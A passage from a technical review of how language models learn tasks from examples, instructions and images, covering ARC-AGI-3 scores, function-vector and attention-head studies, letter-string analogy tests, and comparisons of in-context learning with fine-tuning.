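so a model that takes ten times as many actions as people gets 1%. (The Foundation's formula has the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but its explanation gives 115% as the limit.) Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score zero.

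When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" among the common failures, meaning that a model could learn what one action did and still misunderstand the game. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's system for managing context, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with that system at maximum effort.

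Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from tests that retained different amounts of its context. Under the standard conditions, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard conditions, but were at least 96.7% at every effort setting with OpenAI's system. An evaluator who discards part of a model's context may therefore mistake forgetting for a failure to learn.

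The same issue complicates comparisons between digits and images. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Official set-up, digits | 13.3 |
| Official set-up, images | 47.3 |
| Images, with higher limits, one continuous conversation and notes | 70.1 |
| The same, with stored frames that the model can look at again | 94.1 |
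| The same, with exact pixel values on request | 99.0 |

Han and colleagues take the jump from 13.3 to 47.3 as evidence that visual observations are important. But when they replaced the images with digits in the complete system, the score stayed comparable. A frame takes about 4,000 tokens as digits and 308 as an image, so digits fill the context about 13 times as fast. That could explain why digits did so badly only in the set-up with poor memory. The public games are also easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%, and the Foundation warns against using the public games to measure progress.

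Researchers disagree about how much of the earlier difficulty came from perception. The Foundation argues that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game when a hand-built system guided it, with the grids in the same format. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. Neither result isolates the effect of perception. The hand-built system also supplied a strategy, and it left Opus at 0.0% on another game. The rewritten games could not keep all of the spatial logic, so they may have been easier to understand as well as to read.

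*DiG-bench* has 70 text games with hidden rules. It also tests models with the rules stated, a control that ARC-AGI-3 lacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when it was given them in writing. The written rules included no strategies, so the 51-game difference comes from finding the rules rather than playing by them. Opus 5, a stronger model, won 50 games without being given the rules.

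Finding a rule by playing, however, requires a model both to choose informative actions and to learn from their results, so a model that fails may never have seen the evidence it needed. To separate the two abilities, an evaluator could give the model a record of a successful player's moves on the early levels and then let it play the next one. If the model did much better than after its own exploration, its main problem would be choosing actions. If it did no better, the problem would be learning from the results.

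## Whether different presentations produce the same internal task representation

A model that does equally well after examples and after instructions may have formed the same internal representation of the task both times, or two different representations that lead to the same answers. Unequal performance doesn't show that the representations differ, because a model could form the same one from both prompts and fail to use it in one case. Several research groups have therefore studied what happens inside the model.

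As a transformer reads a prompt, it computes a hidden state for each token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+m_\ell+\sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here h with subscript ℓ is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ, a is the output of attention head j in that layer, and m is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Only the attention heads bring in information from other tokens, so information from the examples must pass through them to reach the end of the prompt. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. These values are all activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

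### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry much of the information about which task the examples show. Their procedure, with antonyms as the task, works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". Keep the prompts it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
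2. Make the prompts uninformative by shuffling the answers among the examples.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer, "dirty", rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the results over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest scores.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector for that task.
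6. Add the vector to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, about a third of the way up the stack of layers.

The score in step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j})=P\left(y\mid\tilde{p},\ a_{\ell j}:=\bar{a}_{\ell j}\right)-P\left(y\mid\tilde{p}\right)$$

where y is the right answer, p̃ is the shuffled prompt and ā is the head's average output from the informative prompts. If "dirty" had a probability of 10% on the shuffled prompt and 14% after the replacement, the head's score would be 0.04. With A as the set of selected heads, the function vector is

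$$v=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in A}\bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

The selected heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ, so each task has its own vector.

Todd and colleagues built each function vector from 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. When the prompt contained a word but no examples, adding the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These scores cover only questions that the model could answer after ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to say what a word means, adding the antonym vector raised how often it gave the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

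Function vector heads also matter in ordinary in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 language models and found that learning from examples depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models. It depended less on induction heads, which find and copy relevant tokens from earlier in the prompt.

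### Comparing examples with instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the procedure to instructions and compared the two kinds of vector on 50 datasets. Llama-3.1-405B wrote the instructions from examples of each task, and the researchers used the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they made three kinds of uninformative version: random tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks. All three matched the real instructions in length and in the probability the model assigned them.

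Vectors from instructions also worked. When the prompt contained no examples or instructions, they raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. With the actual instructions, these models reached about 85%, so the vectors recovered much but not all of the instructions' effect.

The two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each presentation, 7 were shared in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. (Each size has one model with pretraining only and one further trained to follow instructions.) Two random sets of 20 heads would share on average about 0.6 heads in the smaller models and 0.4 in the larger ones, so the overlap is small but well above chance. Some of the overlap may arise only because influential heads cluster in the same layers.

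Comparing only the top 20 heads also exaggerates the separation somewhat. The leading heads for examples had average scores 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as those for instructions, which suggests that the model relies on more heads when it follows an instruction. If many heads have similar scores, small differences determine which make the list, and a head ranked 21st counts as different even if it contributes nearly as much as the 20th.

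To see how far the heads could stand in for each other, Davidson and colleagues tested each set in the other kind of prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rise in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points per head, was:

| Heads selected using | Tested with examples | Tested with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

They conclude that the instruction heads are more useful for examples (0.37) than the example heads are for instructions (0.19). Accuracy mostly showed the same pattern when they built vectors from one presentation's heads and the other's activations. But effects are larger overall with examples, and the example heads are the more useful substitutes when each set is compared with the best heads for the type of prompt being tested. The instruction heads have 25% of the effect of the example heads when tested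 with examples, while the example heads have 28% of the effect of the instruction heads when tested with instructions. In the other three main models, the corresponding figures are 16% to 23% and 33% to 50%.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) looked for attention heads that could be switched off to stop a model from doing a task from instructions while preserving its ability to do it from examples, and vice versa. When the task was forming plurals, switching off one set of heads cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. Switching off heads to disable learning from examples cut accuracy with examples to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. The paper treats this as evidence that the two mechanisms may be separable, but on this task they separated cleanly in only one direction. Following the instruction may also need many of the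 heads used to learn from examples.

Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors to the hidden state at once. This usually gave higher accuracy than adding either vector alone, which they take as evidence that the vectors carry complementary information. Their own control weakens that conclusion, because adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both in some models and tests. Part of the benefit therefore came from adding a larger vector. The advantage of combining the vectors was clearer when the researchers chose the best layer for each intervention. A stricter control would scale one vector to match the length of the two vectors' sum.

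### From text examples to image queries

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) studies multimodal models and reaches an apparently opposite conclusion. It uses six tasks: naming a country's capital, its currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for its young, a food's colour and its flavour. For the colour task, a text example might pair "Persimmon" with "orange", and the model would then be tested with a picture of another food.

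Luo and colleagues extracted their vectors more simply than Todd and colleagues. They took the whole hidden state at the colon before an answer, in a middle layer, and did not select any heads. They then gave the model a picture with no examples and replaced the hidden state at the corresponding colon with the one they had taken. Idefics2, the best of their three models, had these average accuracies on picture probes:

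| What Idefics2 received besides the picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| Five text examples in the prompt | 18% |
| A vector from five text examples | 51% |
| Five image examples in the prompt | 43% |
| A vector from five image examples | 31% |

Text examples in the prompt barely helped, since always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. The model often described the picture or repeated part of the input. But a single vector taken from the same kind of text examples raised accuracy to 51%. The other two models showed the same pattern. One scored 18% after text examples and 32% with the vector, and the other scored 9% and 31%.

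This result shows that the model formed a representation of the task from the text examples but did not apply it to the picture. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model processes the text examples identically whether a word or a picture follows. The representation that works when inserted must therefore have been present when the model failed with the full prompt. From the 18% score alone, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model had not worked out the task. Inserting the vector is a useful control whenever one presentation does badly, provided the evaluator has access to activations.

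The intervention does not show why the model failed to apply the task, because replacing the hidden state at the colon also erases whatever the model had computed there, including any tendency to describe the picture. The model also does not always fail. On three tasks drawn from ordinary questions about photographs, such as the colour of a person's shirt, Idefics2 scored 63% after text examples in the prompt and 69% with the vector. The text examples in that test were detailed descriptions of images instead of single words, which may have made them easier for the model to connect with a picture.

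Base language models can fail in the opposite way, by forming a representation poorly even though they can apply it. Davidson and colleagues extracted vectors from instruction-tuned models and inserted them into the base versions. Accuracy in three of the base models rose nearly as high as in the instruction-tuned ones, but the Llama-3.2 models gained little or nothing.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, argue that models also fail to apply tasks they have learned from image examples. In their task, one object in a set differs from the rest in colour and another differs in shape, and the examples show which kind of difference to report. With four examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 88.4% of the time with text and 63.6% with images. In the middle layers, each example's answer attended mainly to the correct object in its image, even when the model went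 on to get the test question wrong. The token that produces the final answer barely attended to the examples in those layers. It attended to them only in later layers, where the focus on the correct objects had faded.

Wang and Li conclude that the model works out the task but fails to apply it to the probe. The attention pattern is weaker evidence for this than Luo and colleagues' intervention, because if an example's answer is "gray", the model can find the grey object by matching the word to the colour, without noticing that every example is about colour rather than shape.

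### How both findings can be right

Davidson and colleagues report partly distinct mechanisms, while Luo and colleagues report a shared representation. They measured different things:

| | Davidson and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | Examples and instructions, all in text | Text examples, image examples and instructions |
| What they extracted | The summed outputs of 20 heads | The whole hidden state at one token |
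| How they inserted it | Added it to the hidden state | Replaced the hidden state |
| Main evidence | Which heads affect the answer | Whether a vector from text works on pictures |

The hidden state is a sum that includes the outputs of attention heads, and different outputs can add up to the same state. Davidson and colleagues looked mainly at the outputs of individual heads, and Luo and colleagues mainly at the hidden state. Examples and instructions could therefore engage different heads but still produce a similar hidden state, which later layers would use in the same way.

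This makes the findings compatible, but it does not establish that the state is the same, because two different vectors can trigger the same task. In Idefics2, vectors from text examples gave 51% and vectors from image examples gave 31% on the same pictures, so the two were not interchangeable. Luo and colleagues' other evidence is strong for some tasks and weaker for others. When they translated the hidden states into the nearest words, text and image examples both gave "headquarters" for capitals, "currency" for currencies and "species" for Latin names. For flavours, text examples gave "flavor" and image examples gave "yes".

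Both studies tested instructions. In Idefics2, a vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five examples, and the average of the two improved on the five-example vector by 18%. The average of two vectors cannot be longer than both, so this gain is harder to attribute to vector length than the gain Davidson and colleagues found by adding vectors. Averaging could still have helped by cancelling out random variation, which Luo and colleagues could check by averaging two vectors from different sets of examples. Nobody appears to have made both kinds of measurement on the same model, tasks and prompts, which would be the most direct way to compare the findings.

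Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, come closest to finding a shared representation. They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for examples and instructions. Davidson and colleagues found only 4 of 20 heads in common in the same model.

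The way each study selected heads probably explains much of this difference. Davidson and colleagues chose the heads with the largest effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues chose heads by what they express, and their criterion was loose. A head qualified if one of its ten nearest words appeared on a list of task words in at least 10% of the prompts. These heads do affect the answer, since inserting their activity from either kind of prompt recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, while activity from a related task did not have the same effect. They therefore seem to be a shared part of a larger mechanism whose other parts differ between presentations.

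Yang and colleagues also offer an explanation for presentation gaps, which is that a model may represent the task in the same way after two presentations but too weakly after one of them. Prompts that led to right answers activated the shared heads more strongly than prompts that led to wrong ones, and amplifying the heads' activity corrected some of the wrong answers. Ambiguous examples weakened this activity. When the task was to name a product's maker, the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" also fitted the task of naming a product's country, and it strengthened the activity of the heads for the country task instead.

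### Representations that change with format and position

Two sets of examples of the same relation can produce different vectors if their format differs. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles.

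The vectors encoded the format of the questions as well as the relation. In a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French, the antonym vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" as the answer for "salty" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions mainly favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket. Some of this difference is expected, since picking a lettered option is not quite the same task as producing a word.

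Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represent the relation in much the same way in every format. A vector built from these heads favoured "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from. The heads were almost entirely different from those used to build the function vectors, and the new vectors generally had a weaker effect. They could strengthen a task already present in the prompt but could not start one. A model can therefore have a format-independent representation that is not the main driver of its answers.

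Whether a hidden state carries a transferable representation of the task also depends on which token it comes from. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, took hidden states from different tokens in prompts with examples and inserted them into prompts without any. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the hidden state at the colon just before an answer usually let the model perform the task, but those at the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" before each question, almost never did. Yet a simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from nearly any of these tokens. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but the model forms a transferable representation only when it is about to answer.

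This refines the interpretation of Luo and colleagues' experiment, in which text examples were followed by a picture. A usable representation existed at the colons in the examples, but the model had to form it again at the colon after the picture to answer, and it may have failed at that step. This also means a comparison of two presentations has to use the tokens at which each one produces a transferable representation, because comparing any other tokens could make a shared representation look absent.

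Some tasks do not fit into a single vector. On two tasks, counting colours or fruits in a list, the models improved with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of their accuracy. When a prompt required several different operations in a row, the vector taken at the colon supported only the first operation. Representations of the later operations appeared at the commas between the answers, but inserting these representations alone did not fully restore those operations. Li and colleagues conclude that models spread such tasks over several tokens. For these tasks, comparing one vector per presentation would miss much of the model's task representation.

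### Familiar tasks only

Davidson and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used familiar tasks, such as matching countries with their capitals, so their experiments concern task recognition. Davidson and colleagues also left out tasks that a model seldom got right, which would tend to exclude anything it had to learn from scratch. The vector for a familiar task can be very simple, because it needs to select a procedure rather than contain one. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a task rather than performing it.

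Neither study therefore shows whether examples, instructions and images lead to the same representation of a new rule. Researchers could test this by inventing pairings, such as made-up names for objects, and presenting them once as examples and once in sentences. They would then insert the vector from each presentation into a prompt that contains none of the pairings. If the model gave the right names, the vector would have to carry the pairings themselves. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have spread the pairings over many tokens, as it seems to do with counting. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own study, since failing to find a common representation would not prove that none exists.

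## Testing whether a learned rule carries over to new uses

A function vector can show that a model has formed a representation of a task, but not how flexibly the model can use that representation. An evaluator can test this flexibility without access to activations by using a series of test prompts, each less like the examples than the last.

Suppose a prompt lists eight symbols in a fixed order and gives three examples of an invented rule:

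```
Order: # % @ & + ? ^ !

# & +    ->  & + %
@ ? % #  ->  ? % # &
+ ^      ->  ^ ?
```

The rule moves the first symbol to the end and replaces it with the next one in the order. The examples vary in length and in their first symbol, which excludes simpler readings such as "delete the first symbol and add %". A familiar probe would be `& # ^`, with the answer `# ^ +`. The new uses, from near to far, could be:

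| Use | Probe | Answer | An informative wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider range | Transform `% + # ! @ ^ & ? + #` | `+ # ! @ ^ & ? + # @` | The same string with one symbol missing, which suggests a copying slip |
| New domain | Transform "Monday Friday Sunday", using the order of the week | "Friday Sunday Tuesday" | "Friday Sunday Monday", which moves the first item without advancing it |
| Inverse | Find the string that becomes `# ^ +` | `& # ^` | `^ + %`, which applies the rule forwards |
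| Composition | Transform `# & +`, then apply a second rule, reversal, learned from its own examples | `% + &` | `& # ?`, which reverses the string first |
| Statement | State the rule in words or code | Any version that gives the right outputs | "Move the first symbol to the end", which leaves out half the rule |

### Writing probes with one defensible answer

A probe is fair only if the prompt determines its answer. `!` has no successor in the order, and no example shows what happens to it, so a probe that starts with `!` has no single right answer unless another example shows the order wrapping round. A new domain needs an order that people agree on, so days of the week would work but colours would not.

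Two rules can also fit the same examples but give different answers on the probe. The 2024 preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, includes a good case. In a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w, the string x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the shuffled alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For the probe h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j.

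An inverse probe needs a rule that never turns two inputs into the same output. If the rule deleted repeated symbols, many inputs would give the same output, and the evaluator would have to accept any of them. The rule also must not be its own inverse. Reversing a string twice restores it, so a model asked to undo a reversal could succeed by applying the rule again.

In a test of composition, the two rules should give different results when applied in different orders, so that the answer shows what the model did. Errors on the individual rules also lower accuracy on the combined task. A model that gets the invented rule right 90% of the time and reversal 95% of the time would get both right about 86% of the time if the errors were independent, even if it had no trouble combining them. Giving the model the correct intermediate string and asking only for the second step helps locate the failure.

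Tests on long inputs also need to allow for small error rates, which compound over many symbols. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on replacing every letter of a string with the next one in a cyclic alphabet. It uses strings of increasing length and fits the results with curves that assume errors accumulate. A gradual decline in accuracy is consistent with accumulating errors, whereas a sudden failure just beyond the lengths in the examples would suggest that the model had learned a narrower rule.

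Each kind of probe also needs its own control in which the rule is stated, because running a rule backwards or combining it with another is harder even for a solver who knows it.

### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

The main dispute about transfer to a new domain concerns letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. The first pair of strings is the single example, and i j k l is the probe.

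In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on six kinds of change to a string of letters, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting the string. Some problems also required applying the change to numbers or words, as in "cold cool warm". GPT-3 did better than 57 students did on average on most problem types, and the researchers concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

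Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training. They put a shuffled alphabet in the prompt and doubled the step, so that x y l k became x y l b. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. The 121 students they tested did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, although the original study's first author had predicted that people would find the new puzzles much harder too. GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting. Both tasks need only letters already in the string, so GPT-3 seems to have had trouble finding the right new letter.

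Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the ordinary alphabet to different degrees by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with other symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across alphabets, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4% and the best model, GPT-3, 48.8%. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found the same decline in Llama-3.1 70B as the alphabet became more disordered. Lewis and Mitchell's hardest puzzles, which combined three further changes, are weak evidence about transfer because people solved only 26% of them.

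In the journal version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to convert letters into positions. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of such puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, but its score fell to 22.5% when it was told not to use code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped only partly. For intervals from −2 to 2, GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

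The preprint adds that the version with code failed nine of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a double step. In those nine, it wrongly assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it. It measured the step on the one puzzle it solved.

Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet, which seems to count against this explanation. But an analogy also requires the solver to work out the step from the example, which GPT-4 did badly. The reply therefore makes a good case that GPT-4 could carry the rule over once it had a reliable way to find positions. It doesn't support the original claim about GPT-3, which had no such help. A control that states the rule, such as telling the model to replace the last letter with the one two places later, would show how much of the difficulty lies in using the alphabet.

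Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave simpler puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four models:

| Solver | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
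| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Every model did worse than the children on the symbols, although three had done better with Latin letters. In a separate check, Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in all three lists, so trouble finding the next symbol can't explain its 22-point drop. It may explain much of Llama's drop, because Llama did badly on that check with symbols.

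Human scores may have stayed level across alphabets partly because of practice, since the same rules came up in the same order in each one. The models could also have learned from this repetition, because their prompts included the earlier conversation, but they seem to have made less use of it. They also had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room to write out any reasoning first.

All four models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a retest on the leading models of 2026. Reasoning models can write out each letter's position or use code, so GPT-4's result with code probably predicts their performance better than these ten-token answers do.

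### Working backwards

Lewis and Mitchell also used three-by-three grids of digits, in which the solver infers a pattern and fills in a blank cell. When the blank was always at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people 71.5%. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions, so it had not misunderstood the layout. When symbols replaced the digits, it scored 79.2%, close to its original 81.0%, although that version left out the patterns that depend on numerical order. The models could handle new symbols here but had trouble using the same pattern to fill in an earlier cell.

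Stepping backwards through an order is hard for models in itself. Stevenson and colleagues' models did well on the item that asked only for the next letter, but scored between 20% and 44% on one that combined the previous letter with repetition. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solved the successor rule after two examples but did worse on the predecessor rule. Gemma always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time. The examples in these tests showed the backward step directly, whereas an inverse probe of the invented rule requires that step without showing it. The evaluator should therefore also ask for the previous symbol on its own.

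Reversal can also be tested with facts. Berglund and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on sentences such as "B's mother is A" often could not answer "Who is A's son?", a failure they called the reversal curse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on facts with putting them in the prompt. The study gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts and tested it on conclusions that the text implied but did not state.

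Berglund and colleagues' dataset describes fictional celebrities. For half of them, the name always comes before the description. The test gives the model one of these descriptions and four names to choose from. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. When it was fine-tuned on the dataset instead, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names from the other half, which sometimes came after a description in the training data.

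The researchers also tested simple deductions. One text stated that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model had to choose "all troff are yomp" from six statements. Fine-tuning the model on the text gave results somewhat above chance, and putting the text in its context gave much better ones.

A larger test used 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, with made-up nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rephrased facts, in-context learning did slightly better than fine-tuning. Its advantage was larger on reversals and deductions, which use the facts in new ways. But when the text gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer the rest, in-context learning was barely better than fine-tuning.

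The difference probably arises because fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can refer back to it while answering, find the description and read off the name beside it.

Another experiment supports this account. The researchers had a model derive reversals and other conclusions from the text in its prompt, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then performed nearly as well as in-context learning, and in many cases better. The original text already implied these conclusions, but ordinary fine-tuning had not enabled the model to use them to answer questions.

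In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used both methods to teach Llama-3-8B to sort pairs of numbers into two classes with made-up labels. The methods reached similar accuracy, but fine-tuning reduced the model's internal representations largely to the two classes, while in-context learning kept more detail about the numbers. That detail could make other uses possible, though the study did not test any. When the labels in the in-context examples strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair the same label, whatever its numbers.

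In-context learning does not always outperform fine-tuning. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better on some tests, including deductions. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made in-context learning much worse. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with longer prompts. The documents overlapped in content, but the two methods did not receive exactly the same text.

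### Combining rules learned from the same prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues also tested composition, using an invented procedure that resembles differentiation in calculus. It turns an exponential such as 35ˣ into x³⁵ and replaces "sin" with "meep". For a product u·v, it gives

$$v\cdot u+u'\cdot v'$$

where u′ and v′ are the transformed versions of u and v. The product of 35ˣ and sin(x) therefore becomes sin(x)·35ˣ + x³⁵·meep(x). The examples might show exponentials multiplied by polynomials and logarithms multiplied by trigonometric functions, while the probes multiply exponentials by logarithms. The model has seen how to transform each part, but never that pair.

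The model did about as well on new pairs as on new examples of familiar pairs, so the scores showed almost no application gap. With few examples, in-context learning also did better than fine-tuning. However, the score measured overlap with the correct answer, so an answer that kept "sin" instead of writing "meep" would lose little despite breaking one of the rules. Adding examples also hardly changed the score for in-context learning, so it is unclear how much of the procedure the model had learned. Requiring an exact match would be a better test.

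All the examples also used the same product rule, so the model never had to combine two rules it had learned separately. In their earlier paper on the spectrum of in-context learning, Lampinen and colleagues cite two related results. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network that could combine elements of a new artificial language much as people do, and Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied compositions specified by explicit instructions. Neither shows whether a general-purpose language model can combine two rules it has inferred from separate sets of examples. The reversal probe for the invented rule would test this directly, and would also test each rule alone.

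### Stating the rule

Honovich and colleagues introduced an early form of the last probe, which they called instruction induction. The model sees examples of a task and writes an instruction that fits them. Since many wordings can be correct, the most useful score is whether the instruction works. An evaluator can give it to another solver who has not seen the examples, or run the model's code on new inputs. For the invented rule, the test strings should vary in length and first symbol so that an incomplete rule fails.

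A stated rule can also explain a wrong answer. In Webb and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 with code, 38% of the errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. Conversely, models often gave the right grid on ConceptARC with a rule other than the intended one.

Writing the rule down first does not necessarily help a model to apply it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had models write a general strategy from the examples before seeing the question, then use it to answer. They compared this with ordinary prompting with examples:

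| Benchmark | GPT-5, examples | GPT-5, strategy first | Gemini 3 Flash, examples | Gemini 3 Flash, strategy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 94.4% | 88.9% | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| BIG-Bench, held-out tasks | 73.7% | 61.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| MATH-500 | 71.4% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 60.6% |
| StrategyQA, questions needing several facts | 85.5% | 97.9% | 83.5% | 87.3% |

On three of the four benchmarks, both models did worse when they wrote a strategy first, possibly because the written strategy leaves out things that the examples convey, such as how to treat an unusual case. The improvement on StrategyQA is harder to explain, since its questions share a method more than a rule. GPT-5's score there may also be a misprint, because the same figure, 97.93%, appears in the next column for another benchmark.

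Training can improve the strategies a model writes. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for strategies that led a separate, unchanged model to correct answers. On BIG-Bench tasks held out from this training, Qwen3-4B scored 53.3% when given examples, 38.3% when given its own untrained strategies, and 63.0% when given strategies from the trained model. A trained model with 4 billion parameters also wrote better strategies than an untrained one with 32 billion, so the skill of writing a usable rule seems partly separate from general ability.

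The researchers also removed one of the three examples and measured how much the meaning of the stated rule changed. The average change fell from 0.325 before training to 0.087 after. They interpret this as a sign that the model was drawing on all the examples instead of copying one. Vaguer rules would also change less, but the higher scores make it unlikely that the rules had merely become vague.

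This adds evidence that models can learn to state rules in a form that another model can use. It is weaker evidence that they can infer a new rule, because the benchmarks are public and many of their tasks are familiar. Researchers could apply the same method to invented rules and run each stated rule on longer strings, new domains and inverse probes. This would show whether a rule that works on familiar inputs also works for these other uses.

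## Structure that a model encodes but does not use

A model can fail to apply what it has read even when researchers can recover the relevant structure from its hidden states. The best-studied cases use a task in which ordinary words stand for places on a hidden map.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a place directly above, below or beside the current one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the words along the way. For example, if the grid were

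```
lamp  goat  drum  salt
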